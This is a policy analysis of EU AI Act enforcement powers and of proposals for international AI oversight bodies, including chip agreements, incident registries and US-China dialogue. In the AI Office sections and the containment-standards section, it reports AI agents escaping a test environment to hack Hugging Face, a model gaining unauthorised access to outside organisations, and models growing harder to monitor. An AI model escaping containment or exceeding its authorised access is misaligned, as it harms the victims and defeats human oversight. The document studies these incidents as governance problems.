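The British institute tests American models with their developers' consent, whereas the European Union has a legal right to test advanced models that companies sell there and can fine a developer that refuses. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission holds three of the four powers, since it can demand access, judge the results and punish the developer, and it shares the fourth, setting rules. Its leverage over foreign developers comes from their wish to sell to about 450 million people.

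### What the AI Act allows

Article 51 presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model is then classed as having "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer may contest this by showing from the model's abilities that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also place a model trained with fewer operations in this class, and it can change the threshold without a new law, which is much quicker than amending a treaty. But the developer supplies the count, and the AI Office has no right to enter a data centre in Texas to check it.

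A foreign company must appoint a representative based in the EU before it puts a model on the market there (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The AI Office can then deal with the representative instead of the company. According to *Article 54*, a representative who has reason to think the company is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why.

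The Commission's other powers are in Article 91, Article 92, Article 93 and Article 101:

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand the developer's technical documents and other information it needs to assess compliance | It must give its reasons and a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code | The information must be insufficient, or the aim must be to investigate a systemic risk |
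| Measures (Article 93) | Require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | It can order risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised serious concern |
| Fines (Article 101) | Charge up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

The Commission can fine a provider simply for refusing access for an evaluation, without proving that the model is dangerous. The access clause looks broad enough to cover a version of the model with reduced protections, though it doesn't mention one.

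Euratom's inspectors can get a court order to enter a nuclear plant, but the AI Office has no equivalent power over models. It can inspect premises only when it investigates certain AI *systems*, such as a chatbot a developer has built on its own model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Some requests asked how developers secure their models, use outside testers and monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 reported in October that Chinese companies had also received requests.

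The letters were titled "Simple request for information". When the AI Office investigates an AI system, a company may ignore a simple request. For models, however, the Commission can fine a company that fails to comply with a request under Article 91.

By then the Commission had specific incidents to ask about. OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, summarises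 but could not confirm.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that every company had answered the August requests. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

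Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A right to information is of little use in such cases because the developer has no information to provide.

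No public account up to early December mentions a formal evaluation, a mandatory measure or a fine. Four months is short for a European investigation; the Commission took 13 months to fine Apple and Meta under its digital-markets law. But a developer could replace its model before a case of that length ended.

### Who would run the tests

In 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers and policy officials as well as technical experts. That year the Commission invited bids for about €9 million in contracts to help with testing. An independent panel of 60 scientists now supports the AI Office, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is its lead scientific adviser (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*).

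The Commission is building its own secure test environments and says it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. It would not discuss particular model versions, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). No public evidence shows that an EU body tested an unreleased American frontier model in 2026, whereas the British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The AI Office may have had access that it kept confidential. Still, the comparison suggests that developers give early access to testers whose findings help them, and that a legal right doesn't make up for a lack of expertise. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, argues that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to check them, including those about compute and test results.

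### When a developer refuses

The developer in the earlier example of market exclusion earns $40 billion a year. Suppose it is American and earns $4 billion of this in the EU, where it sells a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. The AI Office writes to the developer's representative asking for the results of the developer's biological-weapons tests, and gets a vague answer. The Commission consults a board of national representatives and then demands access for its own testers by a set date, but the developer declines.

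The Commission can now fine the developer up to $1.2 billion, after giving it a chance to respond. It can't order the developer to make the model safer, because that requires an evaluation, which the refusal has prevented. It could still order the model off the market, but it would have to persuade a court that this was necessary and appropriate without having any test results of its own.

The threat to its European sales would probably make this developer cooperate, but it would be weaker for a company that sold less in Europe. A developer with 2 per cent of its sales in the EU could be fined up to one and a half times its annual European revenue. It might leave the EU market to avoid future fines, although leaving would not cancel a fine for past conduct.

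If the developer still refused, the Commission could keep the model out of Europe but would learn nothing more about it. Someone outside Europe could still use the model to attack a European hospital's computers.

The American government might also forbid the developer to cooperate. Under an order like the one against Fable 5 in June 2026, the developer would need a licence to show the model to European testers. It could then face a fine in Europe for obeying American law, or a penalty in the United States for breaking it.

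Now suppose the developer has a more capable model that only its engineers in California use. The Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the EU market (ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*) and don't cover earlier research and development (IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*). The developer therefore seems able to refuse access to this model without being fined.

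The Commission might still argue that the Act applies. According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also limits the exemption for internal use to models without systemic risk. But that passage concerns models that a company builds into a system and then makes available or puts into service, so it would not clearly cover a model that never leaves California.

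Even if a European court accepted the Commission's argument, officials could not enter the developer's offices, and American courts generally don't enforce foreign fines. The Commission could try to collect the fine from the developer's European business, but it could not withdraw a model from a market where the model had never been offered. To see the model, the Commission would need the developer's consent or the American government's help.

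The 2026 incidents raised this problem because the agents escaped during tests. Lawyers quoted by Constantin say the research exemption puts such testing outside the Act's reach. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and the European Commission's *Recital 114* partly supports her by calling for measures along the "entire model's lifecycle".

The answer may depend on which model escaped. If it was already on sale in Europe, an exemption for pre-release research hardly applies. If it was a prototype, the lawyers seem to have the better reading. The reply to the AI Office's November question about which models were involved could therefore determine how far the Office can take the case.

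### Do European rules spread to other countries?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European rules through the market. A company that wants to sell in the EU may find it cheaper to follow those rules everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe. If this works for AI, Europeans could, without a treaty, improve the models that people use in Brazil or Kenya.

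*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews two views on whether the EU's rules benefit other countries. One is that they gain little, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the extra documents only to European customers. The other is that the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements, calls for safety measures in the model itself. Making a different model for each market would be expensive, so the European version could become the worldwide one.

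European rules can change a model worldwide or only in Europe, depending on the rule. If European tests led a developer to retrain a model that gave instructions for making a pathogen, customers elsewhere would probably get the retrained version too. A filter that checks users' questions is easier than retraining to limit to one country.

Developers can also keep products out of Europe. Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU five months late, and in 2024 it withheld models that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation. European users lose out when this happens, which gives the AI Office a reason to be lenient. Keeping a model out of Europe also protects Europeans less than it seems to, because people elsewhere who have the model still compete with European companies and may attack them.

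The United States may retaliate as well. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The Commission still fined Google €890 million under the digital-markets law in July 2026, etailment reports. However, Europe depends on American companies for advanced chips and most frontier models, so a threat to cut off either would be harder to ignore in a dispute over AI.

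Smaller countries would find the European method hard to copy. If a country that provided 1 per cent of the developer's $40 billion revenue threatened the same 3 per cent fine, the developer could leave that market rather than risk paying $1.2 billion, three times its revenue of $400 million there.

Schwab and colleagues looked at what twenty "middle powers" had enacted or proposed by 30 July 2026. They use the term for places, including the EU, that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction placed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings.

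Anton Leicht, whose criticism of middle-power regulation Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that these countries should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. The mapping fits his view that they have little influence over developers, but it doesn't prove that they could never gain more. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for developers. The data also predate the AI Office's enforcement powers, so they can't show whether other governments will follow its example. A group of smaller countries could agree to admit only models that had passed a European evaluation, so that developers who refused one would lose access to more markets. The AI Office would first have to carry out such evaluations.

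## Proposals for an international AI body

The European Commission can demand access to models because developers want European customers, and American officials can ask about foreign data centres because the operators want American chips. Researchers and heads of government have proposed international bodies that would depend less on one market or one supplier. The proposals differ mainly over whether such a body should inspect data centres and companies, or only the governments that regulate them. Some proposals would instead have the United States and China check each other.

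### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the fullest plan for a body modelled on the IAEA. The proposed International AI Agency would have the same three jobs as the IAEA: writing standards, checking compliance and helping countries benefit from the technology. The third would give countries without AI developers a reason to join.

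The agency would grow out of the network of government testing institutes. The institutes would test a generation of models, share what they learned and turn their methods into common standards at AI summits. The agency would then check compliance, at first only by comparing what companies had published with what they had promised. Remote monitoring of chips would follow, using cryptography to hide what the chips were calculating. Finally, inspectors would enter only the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips for tampering. Belfield expects this to take years or decades, and notes that the IAEA did not have its standard inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

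Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would back the agency's findings by refusing to export large quantities of advanced chips to any state it had not found compliant. This is plausible because few companies make up the supply chain. Many steps in making advanced chips are done by only one to three companies, whereas the nuclear goods that exporting countries jointly control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. These chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so five governments could run the scheme. They could start a chip registry with reports from just six companies.

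A state that failed the AI agency's checks would lose its chip supply without another vote. This would avoid a weakness of the IAEA, which can only refer a breach to the Security Council, where a veto can block a response. But the penalty would be hard to apply to the United States, where the main chip designer is based.

Belfield argues that the threat would work because states can't stockpile chips, which go out of date within a few years. This argument is stronger for competition than for safety. Suppose two states each have 100,000 chips of the kind described earlier, and the agreement cuts one off from new chips while the other doubles its computing power every year. After three years, the second state has eight times as much computing power as the first. But the first state's old chips can still complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month, and with better training methods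 that run would produce a more capable model than before.

He expects an agency of American allies that excludes China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese anger at export controls and Western fears of spying. He concedes that the chip agreement might antagonise China further, but says it would at least offer a way to get restrictions lifted by proving compliance. Such an agency could reassure allies about each other, but would do little to ease the larger worry that the American side and China have about each other's developers.

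Two years later, only parts of the plan have advanced. The institutes have tested new models and agreed on some methods, but their network has narrowed its work to measurement. On chips, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026 about protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Japan and South Korea signed, but Taiwan and the Netherlands are not on the list of participants. A chip club is therefore forming without the agency whose judgements it was meant to enforce.

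### The Norwegian-Finnish initiative

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

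News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared this institution to the IAEA. Stubb told Politico that he would also prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN. But InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that he left its form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN. The organisers also chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown in AI development.

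The wording clearly gives the institution only one of the four powers, setting rules. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors, or only helping governments to check each other. The institution would have no power to compel states, since it would convene them and leave them to decide what to do. The appeal also describes testing as mandatory but does not specify who would require it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal creates no agency and defines no thresholds, so governments would still have to negotiate all of this.

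The power to judge whether a model's abilities have crossed a threshold would be the hardest to settle, because somebody has to test the model. If an American institute found that a new model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, the international body would learn of it only if the American government passed on a result that it had good reasons to keep secret. The states that most needed to meet about the model might be the last to hear of the result.

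### Incident reports and containment standards

Incidents are harder for one government to keep secret because the victims also have evidence. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign website, the website's owner can examine the server's records without asking the developer.

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the body would also keep a registry of significant security incidents, which the scientists want to become public eventually. They are asking companies to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work on a formal system, and to keep new frontier models "air-gapped" at first, meaning on computers with no connection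 to outside networks.

A registry that hears from both developers and victims can estimate how many incidents nobody reports. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, victims report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Developers then reported 12 of the victims' 30, or 40 per cent. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total is

40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 went unreported. The method assumes the two groups report independently. Serious incidents probably appear on both lists more often than minor ones, which would make the true total higher.

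Aviation's procedure for investigating accidents would suit an international AI body. Under ICAO's rules, the state where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the states where its manufacturer and airline are based may send representatives. For an AI incident, the victim's country could lead and the developer's home state could supply the logs. No government would have to admit foreign inspectors before an incident.

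Containment standards are harder to check from abroad. Testers can query an ordinary model from anywhere, but they must enter the building to test a model kept on disconnected computers or to inspect the cables. A rule meant to make models safer would therefore make testing more territorial, because the host state decides who enters.

The proposal also has critics. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures rather than to an existential threat. He may be right, but containment standards are meant to prevent such failures. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said four days before the letter that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Her position depends on a reading of the Act that lawyers dispute, at least for models that escape before anyone has sold them in Europe.

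### Certifying states instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization modelled on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and finance. It would set minimum standards and audit each state's regulation of AI, including how well the regulator enforces it. It would certify states that passed. Members would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export chips to those states. Trager, Harack and colleagues leave out military AI because they expect agreement on it to take longer.

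Each state would have to license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and large data centres. The thresholds might be 10^24 operations for a training run and more than 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre. These data centres could not rent capacity to unlicensed companies. The two thresholds are consistent, since 1,000 chips of the kind described earlier take about a month to perform 10^24 operations. Both are low by the standards of 2026, and the training threshold is a tenth of the EU's.

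Trager and colleagues would deliberately keep international inspectors out of the leading AI companies. To judge whether a model was safe, inspectors might need to learn how the company had trained it, and they could take that knowledge home. Some states are believed to have used the IAEA to acquire nuclear secrets. A national regulator poses less of a risk to its own companies. A smaller country that couldn't afford a capable regulator could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies.

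#### Would a country join?

Suppose a country makes a profit of $6 billion a year by exporting AI products and goods made with AI. Meeting the common standard would cost it $1.5 billion a year, counting the regulator's budget, slower product launches and the data-centre business that laxer rules might have attracted. Banning AI products from uncertified countries would cost it another $0.3 billion, because its companies would have fewer suppliers. Its decision depends on how much of its export market the certified countries make up:

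| Certified countries' share of its exports | Profit lost by staying out | Cost of joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $0.9 billion | $1.8 billion | Stay out |
| 30% | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | Either |
| 60% | $3.6 billion | $1.8 billion | Join |

The first members gain little from access to each other's markets, so they need to be large or have another reason to join, such as fear of harm from badly regulated AI. Each new member then makes membership more valuable for the next.

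Members would be tempted to skip the import ban, because a country that quietly kept buying from uncertified suppliers would save $0.3 billion and could still export to other members. If every member did this, countries would lose nothing by staying outside, and the scheme would collapse. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the ban a condition of certification. A country that sends 60 per cent of its exports to members would then risk losing $3.6 billion if it dropped the ban to save $0.3 billion.

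They admit that this makes the scheme brittle if a key member leaves. Suppose one large market accounts for 35 of those 60 percentage points and withdraws. Access to the remaining members is then worth $1.5 billion to our country, less than the $1.8 billion that membership costs, so our country leaves too. Its departure gives the others less reason to stay.

The example also assumes that members can manage without uncertified AI for only $0.3 billion a year. If the United States refused to take part, members would have to ban American models, and perhaps foreign goods designed with them. If that cost the country in the example $5 billion, adding the $1.5 billion for regulation would bring the total to $6.5 billion. This is more than its entire profit of $6 billion, so no share of the export market would make joining worthwhile. The scheme could put pressure on a small country that hosts data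 centres without checking how they are used, much as FATF's lists do, but it would be very hard to use against the country that supplies most of the models members depend on.

Customs officers also could not tell by looking at a car which model had helped to design it. Trager and colleagues mention timber certification, in which each company along the supply chain records where the wood came from, and techniques for marking digital files. Records might work for a chatbot, where the importer knows the supplier, but they seem hard to apply to every component of a car.

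#### What an audit of a regulator would miss

Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA in the 1980s and 1990s, compared its inspections to those of a lift company. He said a notice that the building's owner had inspected the lift might be less credible. Trager and colleagues quote him to explain why countries might want international monitoring, but his point also counts against their own design, in which the United States and China would inspect their own developers and the organisation would see only the regulators' work. ICAO's audits of national aviation regulators had scored the United States well above average but did not reveal the mistake in the Boeing 737 MAX.

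They allow for one remedy, in which a leading state could check other countries' companies itself, as the FAA assesses foreign aviation authorities. They warn that this would be controversial and could make the organisation's own certificate less valuable.

The plans by Belfield and by Trager and colleagues would divide the four powers like this:

| Power | Compute, Belfield | Models, Belfield | Compute, Trager and colleagues | Models, Trager and colleagues |
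|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | The agency | The agency, using the institutes' methods | The organisation sets minimum standards and states write laws | The same |
| Seeing | National regulators, later the agency too | National testing institutes | National regulators, or the organisation if a state asks | Developers or outside testers, who report to the regulator |
| Judging | The agency judges each state | National regulators judge each model, the agency each state | The organisation judges each state | National regulators judge each model, the organisation each state |
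| Compelling | States that export chips | National regulators, backed by the threat to chip supplies | National regulators and import or export bans | The same |

Belfield says the difference is one of degree, since his agency would also begin by relying on national regulators. The two designs differ most on entry to data centres, which would eventually be routine for his agency. He would also have national institutes test the models, whereas Trager and colleagues would leave that to developers or outside testers.

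### Several linked bodies

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, doubted in 2024 that governments would agree on one body for AI. They expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy. If they are right, the practical task is to decide which jobs need an international institution.

In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (2024), a group at Oxford led by Claire Dennis examined nine areas of policy for four reasons to cooperate internationally: harm that crosses borders, companies that can move to laxer countries, governments that lack the skills to regulate alone, and national rules that need to fit together. The group found a strong case for international work on model evaluation, incident monitoring and the oversight of companies that rent out computing power. The case was weaker or mixed for the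 distribution of chips. These findings are consistent with creating an international chip registry while leaving export licences to governments.

Linked bodies could divide the work by function, in line with David Mitrany's approach to international organisation. One organisation could keep the chip registry, the testing institutes could compare models, another office could collect incident reports, and states would keep the power to punish. Each body could start when enough governments wanted it, and a dispute over chips would not have to stop work on testing.

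The drawback of separate bodies is that evidence about one breach may be split among them. Suppose an operator reports 800 chips as scrapped, a power company notices a new customer with a steady demand of 1.2 megawatts, and a hospital reports a cyberattack by a model that nobody recognises. Together, these reports suggest that somebody is using the missing chips to train and run a model, though none of them proves much alone. Analysts in the IAEA can compare such clues within one organisation. Separate bodies would need the right to share confidential data from the start. Otherwise, each might see only part of the evidence, just as each of BCCI's supervisors could examine only part of the bank.

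### A treaty between the leading powers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the race towards superhuman AI, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and supervised those between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to register it and accept monitoring. The parties would also ban research that brought superhuman AI closer or made the agreement harder to verify.

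The limit of 16 chips is less extreme than it looks. At 40 per cent of peak speed, one 16-chip cluster would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, but 100 linked clusters could do it in 18 days. Each cluster would draw only about 24 kilowatts, so a satellite could not find it. The coalition would have to rely on sales records, informants and a right to enter ordinary buildings.

MIRI's draft depends almost entirely on compute monitoring, because testers would receive no new frontier models. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that depends on testing. Above a computing threshold, auditors would examine a developer's models, security and management, and an international network of testing institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. No existing testing institute outside the EU has comparable power over developers. MIRI's researchers accept that the political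 will for their own agreement does not yet exist either.

Rival powers have verified agreements without an international inspectorate. The first American-Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, in 1972, relied on what each side could observe by itself, mainly with satellites. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. A joint commission discussed disputes but could not rule on them. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

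Under an AI treaty of this kind, the two governments would hold all four powers and third countries would have to trust what they were told. This arrangement suited missiles because they were kept on American and Russian soil or on the two countries' submarines and aircraft. It would suit AI less well because third countries host many of the data centres and suffer some of the incidents.

### The American-Chinese dialogue

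After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed on a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

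A channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether the agreement defines an incident and who would answer at each end. The other side would also need to believe the caller. Washington could say that the agents had acted on their own, but the best evidence would be the instructions in the developer's logs. If developers had to preserve those logs, and named experts from both countries could read them after an incident, the governments could use the channel to share proof as well as assurances.

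Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also said the United States would restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

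The United States and China are more likely to cooperate on model evaluation than on compute monitoring. They are in dispute over chips, and China has little reason to help the United States count them. Bessent said before the meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating models before release, though this would not give either side access to the other's models. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution in Washington, considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

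### Money, staff and immunity

An international body that both monitored compute and evaluated models need not be expensive. If it inspected the 100 largest data centres twice a year, and each visit took four inspectors three weeks, including travel and reports, the work would take 2,400 weeks a year. That would require about 55 inspectors, who would cost $14 million a year at $250,000 each. If it also tested 40 models a year, with 15 testers working on each for two months, it would need about 110 testers, who would cost $55 million a year at $500,000 each, and perhaps $1 million of computing for each model. The total is about $110 million a year. Even if managers, secure laboratories and translators doubled that, the annual budget would be less than the price of 8,000 AI chips.

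An international AI body would find it harder to recruit staff than to raise money. Few AI experts would leave a leading developer for a UN salary, and David Lilienthal's advisers had the same worry about nuclear inspectors in 1946. The OPCW generally limits its staff to seven years, which stops countries from treating posts as their own but also means it loses experienced inspectors. An AI body might do better with short appointments, since knowledge of the latest models goes out of date quickly anyway. It would then have to ensure that testers did not go easy on a company they hoped to work for next.

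The source of the money also matters. If the United States paid 22 per cent, as it is supposed to for the UN's regular budget, its share of $110 million would be $24 million. Other members could cover that if Washington withheld it. They would find it much harder to protect a director whom the United States wanted to dismiss, as the OPCW's members learned in 2002.

International staff also need legal protection. Members of the IAEA grant its officials immunity for their official work, and governments may not search its offices or files. An AI body would need at least as much protection, because its files would describe how to get dangerous answers out of current models. It would also need an exemption from export law, or an order like the American one of June 2026 could shut out its foreign testers. Immunity would mean, however, that a developer whose secrets leaked could not normally sue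 the official responsible.

### Where governments stand

Trump told the APEC summit, a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He also called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management. The American AI Action Plan had taken a similar position in 2025. It supported cooperation among like-minded nations but said that too many international efforts promoted burdensome rules or showed the influence of Chinese companies. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* quotes the plan in reporting an appeal by more than 200 prominent people for governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI by the end of 2026. They did not say what the limits should be, and governments have not agreed on any.

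| Government | What it supports | What it has not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Testing methods, cooperation on supply chains and talks with China | Any international body with power to regulate AI |
| China | A World AI Cooperation Organization and talks with the United States | The Norwegian-Finnish appeal |
| Britain | The testing network and the San Francisco declaration | The Norwegian-Finnish appeal |
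| EU | Its own AI Act, and a possible international institution | Nothing, so far, though France, Italy and Poland did not sign the appeal |

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025 and suggested basing it in Shanghai. Xi told APEC's leaders that November that the organisation could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). He said nothing in those remarks about inspecting Chinese data centres or testing Chinese models. An organisation that offers cheap AI and training could still attract many poorer countries, which get little from American export controls.

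The signatories of the Norwegian-Finnish appeal have some influence even without the United States and China. They include leaders from five of the testing network's ten members (Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore) and the Dutch prime minister, whose country makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Elbalad News notes that the published text does not explain the two countries' absence. But a body that could not inspect in either the United States or China would miss most of the world's advanced developers and data centres.

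InfoCom reports that Støre wants smaller forums to do more on the matter: the G7, and the G20 once Britain takes over its presidency from the United States. Britain has the technical expertise to lead this work, but the US government recently showed how quickly it can interrupt the British institute's access to models. The United States and China are both G20 members, so the group could do little against the wishes of either.

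The UN has made most progress on describing the evidence, a job that threatens no country's sovereignty. In 2025 the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel of 40 experts, partly modelled on the UN's climate panel, and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, but the panel has since published its first thematic brief. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, invited experts from frontier developers and testing institutes to take part in the panel's work. The panel can assess what companies and governments disclose but has no right to see anything else.
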